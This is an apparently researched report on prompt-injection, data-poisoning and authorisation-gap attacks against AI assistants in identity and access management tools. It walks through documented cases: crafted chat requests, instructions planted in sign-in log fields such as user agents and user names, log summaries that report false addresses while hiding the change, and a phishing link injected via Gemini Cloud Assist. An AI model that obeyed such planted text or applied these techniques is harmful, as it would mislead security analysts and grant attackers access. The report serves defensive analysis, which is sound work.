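# Prompt and data attacks on generative AI inside enterprise identity and access management tools

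## Generative AI in identity products and how it can be attacked

An identity and access management (IAM) system establishes who each user or program is and decides what it may access. Most sizeable organisations run one, often as a cloud service from a vendor such as Microsoft or Okta. When an employee opens the payroll application, the IAM system first handles authentication by checking a password, phone code or hardware key to confirm that the person signing in owns the account. It then handles authorisation by deciding whether that account may use payroll, and for what.

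That decision depends on entitlements, the specific access rights an account holds, such as membership of the finance group or an auditor role in one application. People change jobs and keep rights they no longer need, so organisations periodically hold access reviews, in which a reviewer confirms or removes people's entitlements. Policies add further conditions. For example, in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service, a Conditional Access policy can require users to pass multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) to sign in. Administrators deliberately exclude one or two break-glass accounts from these policies. These are emergency administrator accounts that still work when a mistaken policy locks everyone else out. The system also keeps sign-in logs of login attempts, including failed ones, and audit logs of changes to accounts, groups and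 policies.

All this is far more text than an identity team can read, which is a large part of why vendors have added language models to their products.

### What language models now do in these products

An identity assistant is any language-model component inside an IAM product or a cloud-administration console, whether it only answers questions or also acts. Okta's *Generative AI use cases* (2025) lists seven uses for such models, among them drafting access policies, writing risk and compliance reports, and answering questions about access. Okta separates this "generative" work, where a human checks the text before anything happens, from "agentic" systems that decide and act on their own. Current products blur this distinction.

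Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security teams, can both summarise identity data and change a user's access. Inside Entra, it draws on users, groups, sign-in logs and audit logs, and Microsoft suggests asking it for a table of one person's sign-ins over the past 48 hours. According to Microsoft's guide to governance scenarios, a user who gets an access-denied error can also ask it for help, and it will pick the least-privileged role that fits the task, check that the user is eligible for that role and activate it, all inside the chat.

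Other Entra components start work without a user prompt. Microsoft says the Conditional Access Optimization Agent runs every 24 hours, looks for new users and applications that no policy covers, and suggests a policy to cover them. According to Microsoft's *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), it also uses threat data from Microsoft Defender, the company's attack-detection product. Entra's Access Review Agent recommends decisions to reviewers, who make the final decision.

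Google's Gemini Cloud Assist is a cloud administration tool, not an IAM product, but it is relevant here because many access rights are managed in cloud consoles. Google Cloud invites users to ask it who holds a given role, or which command would grant one. SailPoint, which sells identity governance software, says its Harbor Pilot queries identity data, drafts workflows and files access requests. The assistant from JumpCloud, a smaller directory vendor, performs single or bulk administrative tasks from a chat panel, according to JumpCloud's *Get Started*.

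Okta's equivalent combines its Managed MCP Server with a language model the customer chooses. The server connects outside language-model clients to Okta's programming interfaces through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and has no chat window of its own. According to release notes dated 11 November (Okta, 2026), AI agents can suspend and unlock users, reset their authentication factors and rewrite the rules that automatically assign people to groups.

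AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026) describes a tool that also drafts access policies, but does so through deterministic analysis of program code and infrastructure plans. The analysis doesn't use an AI model, so it isn't open to prompt attacks. AWS notes that AI coding assistants can call the tool. Those assistants can still be manipulated.

| Product | What it reads | What it may write | Who approves |
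|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Copilot in Entra | Users, groups, sign-in and audit logs, access reviews, role assignments | Activates and deactivates privileged roles for which the user is eligible | The user asks in chat |
| Microsoft Conditional Access Optimization Agent | Policies, users, group membership, directory roles, audit logs, device settings, custom instructions, uploaded files | New policies in report-only mode, if the setting allows; changes to existing policies after approval | An administrator, or the approver of a linked change request |
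| Google Cloud Gemini Cloud Assist (cloud administration) | Cloud resources, policies, role grants, recent changes, the open console page, earlier conversation | Commands for the user to copy; changes to resources with consent | The user, for each change made through chat |
| SailPoint Harbor Pilot | Identity data and product documentation | New workflows (no edits to existing ones); access requests for oneself or, if enabled, for others | An administrator reviews and deploys workflows; the user chooses which items to request |
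| Okta Managed MCP Server (early access) | Users, groups, application assignments, policies, System Log | Account status, factor resets, group rules | The granted permissions set the limit; any confirmation step depends on the client |
| JumpCloud AI Assistant | Users, devices, applications, events | Single or bulk administrative tasks | The administrator confirms first |

Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of what the Conditional Access agent does by default. According to Microsoft's overview, the agent creates report-only policies (policies whose effect Entra logs without enforcing them) by default, but according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, that ability is off until an administrator turns it on. The settings article covers preview features that the overview lacks, so it is probably newer. Either way, the agent's account automatically receives eleven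 permissions, ten to read and one to create report-only policies.

The Okta cell is also less certain than it looks. In March, Okta (2026) added human oversight for destructive actions to its separate open-source MCP server, but the managed server may not behave the same way.

### One question, from the keyboard to the answer

Suppose an administrator types one of Microsoft's sample requests into the chat panel, asking for the recent risky sign-ins of an employee named Karita. Vendors document parts of what happens next, and the rest can be inferred from how tool-using assistants generally work.

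1. The product assembles an input for the model. It opens with the system prompt, a text in which the vendor sets out the assistant's role, its rules and the tools it can call. The tool list may differ from user to user. Okta's server compares each tool with the permissions in the user's access token and removes the ones that don't match, so the model never learns of them, as Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* explains.

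2. The administrator's question goes in after that, with whatever context the product adds. Gemini Cloud Assist includes the conversation so far and, by default, the console page the user has open. In one of the examples from Google Cloud, the user asks for a command that lets a group view a project and then simply tells the assistant to change that to editor access. The follow-up only makes sense because the earlier exchange is still in the input.

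3. The model produces a tool call: a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, here a query for Karita's risky sign-ins. The model itself never touches the directory. Ordinary program code picks up the tool call, checks permissions and runs the query. For some simple requests that return long lists, Microsoft shows the administrator the underlying query, which makes it possible to check that the assistant looked up the right thing.

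4. The records come back, and the product places them in the model's input as text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) follows the same pattern with documents: the product fetches stored text that matches the question and places it in the input before the model answers.

5. The model runs again over the longer input and produces either an answer or a further tool call. Microsoft gives the example of a request that requires Copilot to find users recently flagged as risky, then search the audit logs for newly created groups, then summarise both. Each round adds more records.

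6. The product displays the answer or carries out a change, with a consent step in between where the vendor has built one.

Step 4 is the important one because some of the text in the model's input now comes from whoever tried to sign in as Karita. This happens even though the administrator and the vendor are honest and the query is exactly the one the administrator wanted.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

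A language model doesn't receive three labelled folders. The product joins the system prompt, the question and the records into one long text, and a tokeniser cuts that text into tokens (word fragments, each with a number). If *s* stands for the tokens of the system prompt, *u* for the user's question and *r* for the retrieved records, the model computes a probability for each next output token *y*ₜ:

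P(*y*ₜ | *s* ‖ *u* ‖ *r* ‖ *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where ‖ means joining one sequence to the end of another. Every token in *r* can influence the result through the same machinery as every token in *s*. Nothing in the formula marks *s* as commands and *r* as mere content.

Developers separate the parts of the input with reserved tokens and train the model to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved document. This works much of the time. But the boundary markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate, and the model has only a trained tendency to respect them, which can fail on wording that the training didn't cover. Parameterised queries solve a superficially similar problem in databases. The programmer fixes the structure of the command before the database inserts the user's text as a value, so the text cannot become part of the command, whatever it contains. A language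 model has no stage at which anyone could fix the structure in advance.

It would also be hard to add one, because the records are supposed to change the output. A summary of Karita's sign-ins that didn't depend on the sign-in records would be worthless. Some data also consists of instructions by design. The Conditional Access agent accepts uploaded files that describe an organisation's naming conventions and procedures, and it has a custom-instructions field for exceptions. One of Microsoft's examples for that field tells the agent to keep the break-glass group out of any policy that requires multifactor authentication. This is good practice when an administrator writes it, but the same sentence in a newly created account's display name would be an attack, and the wording doesn't show who wrote it. Microsoft does validate the group name or identifier in a custom instruction, but that only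 confirms that the group exists.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

The danger here is that of a confused deputy, a program with more authority than the requester that is led to use it on the requester's behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file in that directory as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler could not track whose authority it was using for each write.

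Most chat assistants in the table work by on-behalf-of access: the assistant acts with the permissions of the signed-in user. Microsoft promises that Security Copilot "doesn't go beyond the access you have", and Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist* states that the assistant has the same permissions as the person asking. If the products enforce it correctly, this is a strong limit on employees who ask for records above their level, because the query fails. It helps much less when hostile text arrives inside the records, because the signed-in user is then an administrator and the attacker gains the use of that administrator's permissions. According to Google Cloud, the audit log also records what Gemini Cloud Assist does through chat under the user's name, so an investigator would need other evidence to work out whether the administrator intended it.

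Background agents increasingly run under an agent identity, a separate account with its own permissions and log entries. This makes the log clearer, but the agent can still be a confused deputy, tricked into misusing whatever permissions its account holds. There may also be nobody watching, since some autonomous agents run without human intervention. Okta recommends key-based sign-in for these agents.

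### Prompt-level and data-level attacks

In a prompt-level attack, or direct prompt injection, the attacker manipulates a model through text they submit as a user, perhaps to make it reveal its system prompt or call a tool it should not use.

A data-level attack reaches the assistant through the content it reads. It can use indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while serving someone else. It can also use data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the documents, records, memories or training examples a model relies on to change its later outputs. Poisoned content doesn't need to contain instructions. For example, a forged procedure might state as fact that contractors normally hold a certain role, and a filter that looks for commands would not flag it.

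The levels overlap somewhat. An employee who types a manipulative sentence into a chat box is attempting a direct injection. If the product saves that sentence in an access request and another assistant later reads the request for the approver, the sentence becomes an indirect injection.

Two standard taxonomies cover attacks on generative AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, lists ten risks, numbered LLM01 to LLM10, in the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and by what the attacker controls in the 2025 edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2.

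| Attack | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 | NIST AI 100-2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | LLM01, Prompt Injection | Direct prompting attack; the attacker can query the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | LLM01, Prompt Injection | Indirect prompt injection; the attacker controls a resource the model takes in |
| Poisoned documents or records in a RAG store | LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning; LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Knowledge-base poisoning, a form of indirect prompt injection |
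| Poisoned training examples | LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning | Data poisoning, a supply-chain attack |

Other OWASP entries describe the damage that follows. Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) covers leaked identity data, and Excessive Agency (LLM06) covers an assistant that has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. In December 2025, OWASP added a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. For the products in the table that take actions, its entries on goal hijacking, identity and privilege abuse, and poisoned memory and context fit better than the older list does.

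NIST's classification is more useful for identity systems because it separates direct from indirect prompt injection. OWASP groups them under one entry, which makes sense for developers because the model has the same weakness in both cases. But an identity team needs to know who can carry out each attack. Direct injection requires access to the chat window, while someone who can reach only the login page may still be able to attempt indirect injection.

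### Who can write what

The strongest evidence for attacks on identity assistants comes from researchers' demonstrations on an identity or cloud-administration product, followed by demonstrations on comparable enterprise assistants that handle email or documents. The routes below have the weakest support because they are inferred from vendor documentation. Documentation can establish that an attacker controls a piece of text and that an assistant reads that kind of record, but testing is needed to establish whether the model would follow instructions in that text.

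An outsider without an account can still attempt to sign in, and the failed attempt is logged. Okta's *System Log management* gives a sample task of reviewing one user's failed sign-ins, with the time, location and client for each. The outsider chooses the user name, and software on the outsider's machine normally supplies the client description. If the log tool passes these strings to the model unaltered, the outsider can put a few words into an administrator's prompt with little effort. Outsiders can also publish web pages, and Security Copilot has website plugins that fetch web content.

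A guest is an outside user, typically from a partner firm, whom the organisation has added to its directory. Someone outside the organisation usually chose the guest's name and email address. The Conditional Access agent scans for new users every day, and Microsoft treats large numbers of guests as a common reason for unwanted suggestions, so the agent's analysis does include guest accounts. Guests with the right roles can also switch into a customer's tenant (its separate instance of the service) and use Security Copilot there directly.

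Employees may be able to use the assistant directly. Once an administrator enables SailPoint's Harbor Pilot for end users, any of them can ask it to find and request access for themselves or, with a further setting, for other people. They can also specify start and end dates. Employees can also write to records that assistants read, such as profile fields they are allowed to edit and documents on shared drives.

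A delegated administrator runs one part of the system, such as a helpdesk or a single application, and can name groups, describe applications and write text that more senior colleagues' assistants will read. Security Copilot's role table shows a less obvious way to attack those colleagues. The contributor role gives no access to security data, yet Microsoft allows contributors to upload files by default and to share promptbooks, which are saved sequences of prompts, with the whole tenant. A contributor could publish a promptbook that looks helpful, and if a more powerful administrator ran it, the prompts would execute with that administrator's permissions. As with Hardy's compiler, a less privileged user would be exploiting permissions that belong to someone else.

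Suppliers perhaps have the widest reach, and they are the hardest to list because they write in so many places. A software vendor chooses the name and description of the application it registers in a customer's directory. A managed service provider may hold delegated administrator rights in dozens of customers' tenants, and Microsoft supports several ways for such providers to use Security Copilot on a customer's data. A plugin's developer writes the description that guides when the model calls it. The company that trains the model chooses the training data, which customers have almost no way to inspect.

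## Crafted requests to identity assistants

An attacker who can type to an identity assistant can get something they shouldn't have in two ways. They can use direct prompt injection, which makes the model break its rules, or they can make an ordinary request that the assistant fulfils as its builder intended, even though the attacker has no right to the result.

People often use "prompt injection" for both instruction overrides and authorisation gaps, which are different failures. An override makes the model depart from its instructions, whereas in an authorisation gap the model works as intended but no part of the product checks whether the person making the request has the right to make it. For example, a finance director who asks for the latest message in her own mailbox should get it, but if a stranger sends the same sentence and gets the same message, the authorisation is at fault. Better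 training or a filter for hostile wording might stop an override, but neither can do much about a politely worded request from someone who has no right to make it.

### Chatting with a help-desk or administration assistant

An identity assistant responds to an attacker's chat message with either an answer or a tool call. The attacker can also get an employee to submit the prompt unknowingly, through a link that contains it. The harm depends mostly on whose permissions the tool call uses. Security Copilot and Gemini Cloud Assist use on-behalf-of access, so they act with the user's permissions. An assistant for outside customers usually can't do that, because customers have no accounts on the company's internal systems. It uses its own connection instead, shared by everyone who chats.

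Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes a test of such an assistant, a booking agent that the security company's researchers built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making AI agents without programming. They filled a SharePoint file with invented customer names and card numbers, then gave the agent actions to create a reservation, fetch one by its number and update one. A knowledge base held the prices of extras such as spa days. The researchers also wrote restrictive instructions for the agent, then tried three things.

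The agent at first refused to say which tools it had. When the question was reworded to look like part of the agent's own instructions, the agent listed every action with a description. In this attack, called an instruction override, a message that imitated the system prompt was enough to overcome the model's training.

Next, the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned all three with the customers' card details. They had chosen an action that fetches a single item, expecting it to limit each customer to one booking at a time, but the model called it once per number. Nothing checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking, so the request needed no injection, and even a single lookup would have exposed a stranger's card.

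Finally, they told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. Tenable calls this a prompt injection, but explains it by the agent's permission to edit reservations, which also covered the price field. I think it falls between the two failures. No customer should be able to set a price, so a well-behaved model would have refused, but a tool that could write only dates and guest numbers would have prevented the change whatever the model did.

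The test is limited evidence because Tenable built the agent it attacked, reported no attack success rate and sells a product for securing AI systems. The target was also a comparable enterprise assistant rather than an IAM product.

The design of the tools carries over to identity assistants. Quarkslab, a French security firm, locates the confused deputy in the tool, the component that reaches the database, and Tenable's tools would have protected employee records no better. A directory record also mixes harmless fields with consequential ones. If a help-desk assistant lets employees correct their own details, and the organisation assigns people to groups automatically by department, an employee who asks the assistant to "correct" the department field could gain a new entitlement, much as the researchers got a free trip. This scenario is an inference, and it fails wherever the assistant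 uses on-behalf-of access and the employee can't edit that field.

However, on-behalf-of access doesn't work for a common help-desk job, resetting a lost password. The user can't sign in, so the assistant has no user permissions to act under. It has to use its own permissions and verify the user's identity another way.

Attackers exploited this situation in 2026 at Meta, which had connected an AI support assistant to account recovery on Instagram. According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers used a network connection that appeared to come from near the target's home town, asked for a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. They told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let them reset the password. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by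 the breach, which started on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May.

Meta said the assistant "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to check the address against the one on file, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Meta is describing its own breach, but its explanation is consistent with the method of attack. The developer Simon Willison (2026) likewise thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. The account's rightful owner could have typed the same request and should have received the same help.

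In the Instagram case, an assistant handed over accounts at scale through an identity function that enterprises also automate. Instagram is a consumer service, so the case doesn't show that any enterprise IAM product has this flaw. The attackers said their method failed on accounts with multifactor authentication. However, Okta's Managed MCP Server gives AI agents a tool to reset authentication factors, so a help-desk assistant with that permission and no separate identity check could remove that protection.

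### The justification in an access request

Forms for requesting an entitlement usually include a field for the reason. Suppose an employee requests an auditor role in the payroll application, and a model recommends approval or denial based on the stated reason, the employee's job, and the role's description. Because the employee writes the reason, they can use it to give the model instructions or to lie, perhaps by claiming that a manager has already agreed.

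The model may have no permission to grant access, but its recommendations influence the approver, who does have that permission. If the approver follows recommendations without much thought, or the organisation approves low-risk requests automatically, the attacker needs to manipulate only the model.

A search of research preprints found no published test of injected justification text against an access-approval model. The attack is therefore an inference, though several related experiments make it plausible. It would work only on products that pass the justification to their model.

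The closest evidence comes from hiring. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models that screened candidates against a job's requirements, using 56 résumés. A user without authority asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. When the prompt gave no information about who was asking, the models complied 65% of the time. A ban on changing the instructions, or a rule about which roles could change them, cut this to 6%.

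The 65% is partly an authorisation gap, since a model that has no information about who is asking can't refuse on those grounds. The 6% is more worrying for access requests, because the models sometimes broke the rule even though it was in the prompt. When the model itself is responsible for checking authority, overriding the model also defeats the check. A low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring by itself, because a refused employee can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a run of ten refusals ought to attract attention.

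*Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a research system that uses language models to extract access rules from written documents. When the researchers inserted 24 adversarial sentences, the system produced the grant the attacker wanted for 16 of them. A policy document differs from the justification field in an access request, but in both cases a model turns someone's writing into a decision about access.

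### What happens when a model decides access

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models decide access when nobody is attacking them, using permission requests from smartphone apps. The 307 people in the final sample, from the US and UK, each wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decided whether apps should get access to things like their location, contacts or camera. They made 14,682 decisions on 111 tasks. In 84 tasks, participants saw only the app and the permission. The other 27 added a scenario, such as an app asking for contacts during set-up.

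Six models did the same tasks as the participants without seeing anyone's preferences, and agreed with the majority on 75% to 86% of them, depending on the model. Agreement with individuals was lower because participants made different decisions. GPT-4o matched 66% of individual decisions without the person's privacy statement and 70% with it. With the statement, agreement ranged from 22% to 100% across individuals.

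The 86% can easily give a false impression of safety because it measures agreement with a majority, which can be wrong. The tasks with a clear right answer are more informative. In six of them, the app plainly needed the permission for what the user was doing, and every model allowed all six. In another six, the request was unnecessary or unrelated to the app's purpose and should have been denied. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all of these, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 denied five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three. The majority of participants denied four. Groschupp and colleagues found that some models wrongly allowed requests when the justification sounded plausible, for example that a booking app needs a user's location because it offers a location-based service.

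Six tasks are too few to rank these models, and newer ones may do better. But requests that should be denied and come with a plausible reason are exactly the ones an access approver has to catch. An overall agreement rate is a poor measure of how well a model catches them, because most requests in such a sample are not attempts to deceive.

The models did better on average when they read the participant's preferences. GPT-4o allowed something the participant had denied in 10% of decisions, down from 16%, and Mistral did so in 6%, down from 10%. On the unnecessary requests, however, Mistral's share doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. Permissive preferences could lead a model to grant access it would otherwise have refused.

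The study also gives a more favorable estimate, that the models' decisions were right 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. Some of this comes from participants who at first disagreed with the model but changed their minds after reading its explanation. Among those who had disagreed over whether to allow or deny, 49% ended up preferring the model's decision. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correct explanations from merely persuasive ones. A good explanation can correct a careless access approver, but a manipulated model could justify a bad grant just as fluently.

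A more cautious approach lets such a model decide only when it is confident. With GPT-4o, the researchers required 100% confidence to allow and 50% to deny, and passed everything else to the user. The model then handled 64% of tasks and never allowed anything the participant had denied, but 30% of its decisions denied something the participant would have allowed. The method also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's confidence rose with the level of agreement among participants but GPT-4.1's did not.

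None of these figures measures resistance to attack. The study assumed that apps would not use prompt injection or plant false claims in their descriptions, and that the privacy statement could be trusted because the phone's owner had written it. That last assumption does not hold for an enterprise access request, where the person who wants access writes the free text. An attacker might also be able to write text that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the request would then pass the confidence threshold. The models' training covered Android and its popular apps, but it may have included very little about a company's in-house payroll system.

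*LLMAC* (2026) proposes using a language model as a single layer for enterprise access decisions, which would combine role-based rules, attribute-based rules and the discretion of resource owners. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) is more sceptical. It gives the example of a model that rightly gives a medical summary to a clinician but then fails to withhold it from an office clerk. It also criticises most earlier studies for representing permissions as short text labels instead of enforceable rules. It therefore uses database queries, where ordinary code can verify whether a given role may see the result.

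### Forms and mailboxes that start a workflow

Some AI workflows start without a sign-in. A company might publish a support address and have a workflow read each incoming message, use a model to determine what the sender wants, fetch the information and send a reply. Anyone on the internet can supply the input, but the workflow runs with the permissions of whoever built it or of a shared service account.

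In September 2026, the security company Noma named the resulting attack "workflow identity hijacking". In the example from IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?*, an attacker writes to an organisation's public support address, asks for sensitive information from the finance director's most recent email, and receives it. The message contains no hidden instruction and doesn't try to confuse the model, so the attack relies only on an authorisation gap. *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) likewise describes the attacker sending a benign request, which the workflow carries out as designed.

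Noma says it found the risk in Google Workflows and reported it to Google. According to Noma, Google acknowledged the report and confirmed a fix, but IT Brew gives no details of what Google changed.

Google's documentation for Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated flows across Gmail, Drive and other services, shows how such a gap could arise, though Noma may have tested a different product. Google says that a new flow has the same access to data as the user who created it by default, but says elsewhere that each step gets only the minimum permissions it needs. This restriction limits the damage from a flow that only reads a calendar, but it helps less with a flow that reads its owner's mail and replies to strangers, because that job already requires all the access the attacker wants.

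On 17 August, about three weeks before Noma's disclosure, Google (2026) announced audit records that identify a flow and its owner, and a dashboard where administrators can suspend flows or revoke particular permissions. Google also offers a setting that requires human approval before high-risk steps. It isn't clear whether any of these features are connected to the fix. The approval setting could interrupt an attack if the approver noticed who sent the request. The audit records would help afterwards, although the owner's name doesn't show whether the outside sender was entitled to an answer.

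The security executives whom Alger quotes mostly agree that filters won't catch this attack, because it contains no adversarial wording to detect. Several work for companies that sell identity or access products, so they have an interest in calling it an identity problem, but the argument still holds up. Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust, one of those vendors, identifies it as the confused deputy problem that Hardy described in 1988, and the attack closely resembles Hardy's compiler example.

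The two failures are also easy to confuse in Noma's advice. Sasi Levi, who leads its security research, suggests telling the first step of the workflow to check where an email came from and drop anything from outside the organisation. If a model performs that check by following instructions in its prompt, an attacker can try to override them with a crafted message. Levi also recommends an explicit authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action. Ordinary code can perform this second check outside the model.

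A public entry point can also expose a workflow to instruction overrides. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how text in a public GitHub issue about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, led to the compromise of a Google Cloud project. Unlike Noma's attacker, who simply made a request, this attacker manipulated the model.

Neither Noma's target nor Gemini CLI is an IAM product, so applying these findings to IAM tools takes some inference. Similar attacks would most likely arrive through the forms and mailboxes that identity teams use to deal with people who don't have working accounts, such as new contractors or employees who have lost a phone. A workflow that creates accounts or resets sign-in methods for these people needs an administrator's rights over the directory. If it doesn't verify the sender's identity, a stranger could obtain a contractor account by asking for one,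 and the log would show an authorised workflow completing an approved task. An agent identity would show that the workflow, not a human administrator, created the account, but it wouldn't reveal that the contractor doesn't exist.

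## Instructions hidden in sign-in logs and directory records

An attacker usually needs an account, or an employee who accepts a file, to plant text in a company's documents. An attacker with neither can still leave text in a log through a failed sign-in, and an identity assistant may read that log. Security teams need to keep the log because a run of failed sign-ins is often the first sign that someone is guessing passwords.

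An injection attempt takes almost no effort. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can carry both an attack and the instruction to overlook it. The text stays in the log until someone asks about it. Attackers normally try to leave few traces, but a noisy attack helps them here because a burst of failed sign-ins prompts an administrator to ask the assistant what happened.

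That administrator has rights the attacker lacks. According to Microsoft, a read-only role such as Security Reader is enough to ask Security Copilot about sign-in logs, while asking about groups requires a role such as Groups Administrator. Someone who holds both roles may ask both kinds of question in one conversation.

An attacker can write text into only some log fields. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) divide cloud log fields into those the provider derives, such as the source address, and those the client supplies, such as the user agent (text in which a browser or other program describes itself). An attacker can change the source address by routing traffic through another one, but can't write a sentence in that field. Their investigation agent groups events using only provider-derived fields, but they acknowledge that it still passes client-supplied text to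 the model without the safeguards they recommend. None of the six earlier systems they compare it with treated log text as untrusted.

### LevelBlue's three failed summaries

In September 2025, the security company LevelBlue published *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, which describes experiments by its consultant Tom Neaves. He had a language model read log entries from a database and instructed it, in a short system prompt, to help security analysts and summarise the logs. The set-up imitates the assistants that security teams use, but it isn't a named product.

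Neaves started with a web server. He added an instruction to the user agent of an ordinary request, telling the model to report a different source address and not to mention the change. The model's summary gave the false address. The attack also worked when he put the instruction in the address of the requested page, which requires only a browser. He then tried a different model with SSH, a service for logging in to a server's command line. He put the instruction in the user name of a failed login, and the summary again gave the false address.

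The third test is closest to identity work. When a login fails, Windows records event 4625, which includes the attempted user name and domain. Neaves expected these fields to be too short to hold instructions, since the documentation he found limited user names to 20 characters. He tried 30 characters, then 120 in each field, and Windows recorded all 240. In a separate login attempt, he used the user name field to ask the model to report a different workstation and address, and the domain field to ask it to keep the change secret. A third model followed both instructions, and its summary placed the failed login on a workstation called PAYROLL at an unrelated address.

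The same summary also wrongly said that the login specified no domain, although the domain field held a whole sentence. It advised the analyst to check the false address for signs of compromise. The planted text was missing from the summaries in all three tests, so an analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it. The log entries still contained the true details.

LevelBlue doesn't disclose which models it tested, and each case is a single demonstration without an attack success rate. A commercial product's system prompt would probably include a warning about untrusted text, but the one in these tests didn't. The tests show that a few words in a login field can change a summary, but not how often this would happen.

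LevelBlue at first withheld the Windows test because it was in discussions with the vendor. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, published in January 2026, identified the vendor as Microsoft and said that Microsoft had judged the report on field length to be below its bar for immediate servicing. That decision is defensible because the failure happens in the model that reads the user name, and recording a long name is not in itself a security hole. A shorter field might not help much. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, split their instructions across several log entries and still succeeded 76.4% of the time. An attacker limited to 20 characters could try the same with a series of failed logins.

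### The Gemini Cloud Assist finding

The best evidence from a real product concerns Gemini Cloud Assist. Tenable describes the attack in an advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (TRA-2025-10), and in a longer account, *The Trifecta*.

1. The researchers sent a web request to a mock victim's Cloud Function, a small program that runs on Google's servers when a request arrives. They put their text in the user agent.

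2. Google Cloud's logging service stored the request with the user agent intact.

3. Playing the victim, the researchers opened the log viewer and had Gemini explain the entry. A general question about the latest function execution could also have led Gemini to fetch it.

4. Gemini read the raw entry. The planted text began with characters that closed the surrounding data structure, so the rest no longer looked like the value of a user agent field.

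5. Gemini's summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page.

The viewer showed the planted text only if the user expanded a section called "Additional prompt details". Otherwise, the user would have seen a link that seemed to come from Google's assistant. In Tenable's video, the attacker then phishes the victim's credentials.

Tenable demonstrated only this phishing attack on Cloud Assist. It says it "should be possible" to have Gemini search for IAM misconfigurations and put the results into a link, because the assistant had permission to query the Cloud Asset API, an interface that lists an organisation's cloud resources. The advisory also lists unauthorised actions and elevated access as potential outcomes. Neither account describes a successful test of these. The IAM search would be the more serious result for an identity team, since an attacker could use a list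 of badly configured permissions to choose which account to target. The attacker would receive the list only if the victim clicked the link.

According to Tenable, the attacker needed network access to a service but not necessarily IAM permission to use it. Possible entry points included load balancers, storage and several other Google Cloud services, so an attacker could have sent the same text to many organisations and waited for someone to open a log.

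Tenable reported the problem on 19 December 2024, and Google confirmed it on 2 January 2025. Google awarded a bounty on 6 February and was rolling out a fix by 25 February. On 5 March, it told Tenable that it had fixed the problem. Tenable published its advisory on 19 March and rated the risk medium.

Google fixed the flaw by no longer displaying clickable links in log summaries. Gemini now prints the full address next to the link text, so users can see where it leads. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes the flaw as patched, which is fair for the phishing link, but the change Google described affects only the output. Gemini can still read attackers' text in the logs, and a summary that names the wrong workstation can do harm even without a link.

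Liv (2025), who found the flaw, also looked at Azure Copilot, Microsoft's cloud-administration assistant, and reported in *Read Between The Logs* that it did not yet seem mature enough to be susceptible. This is weak reassurance, because if Azure Copilot was safe only because it did less with logs in mid-2025, it could have become vulnerable as Microsoft added features.

### Which identity fields an attacker can write

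Tenable considers logs the most serious case because outsiders can write to them, but warns that resource metadata could also carry instructions. The equivalent in an IAM system is text in a directory record, such as a device name or group description. Fewer people can write to these records, but the text stays there until someone edits it.

Some directory text also gets copied into logs. According to Microsoft, an Entra sign-in record includes the application's display name. If a supplier put instructions in that name, they would appear in the log every time an employee signed in to the application. This field is harder for an outsider to exploit. Expert Insights' *Hackers Secretly Collecting Entra ID Data Without Triggering Security Alerts* reports that Entra processes sign-in attempts with a made-up application identifier but leaves the application's name blank.

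The device name is similar, but it appears in the sign-in log only if the device is registered in Entra, according to Microsoft's *deviceDetail resource type*. Attackers can register devices too. detection.fyi, a site that collects attack-detection rules, describes phishing kits that capture a user's session and then register an attacker's device.

The attempted user name and user agent are much more open to hidden instructions. According to Microsoft, Entra's log has a column for whatever identification the user provided to sign in. *Get-AzureADAuditSignInLogs* (Singh, 2022), a Microsoft forum post, includes a screenshot showing that the log also has a user agent field.

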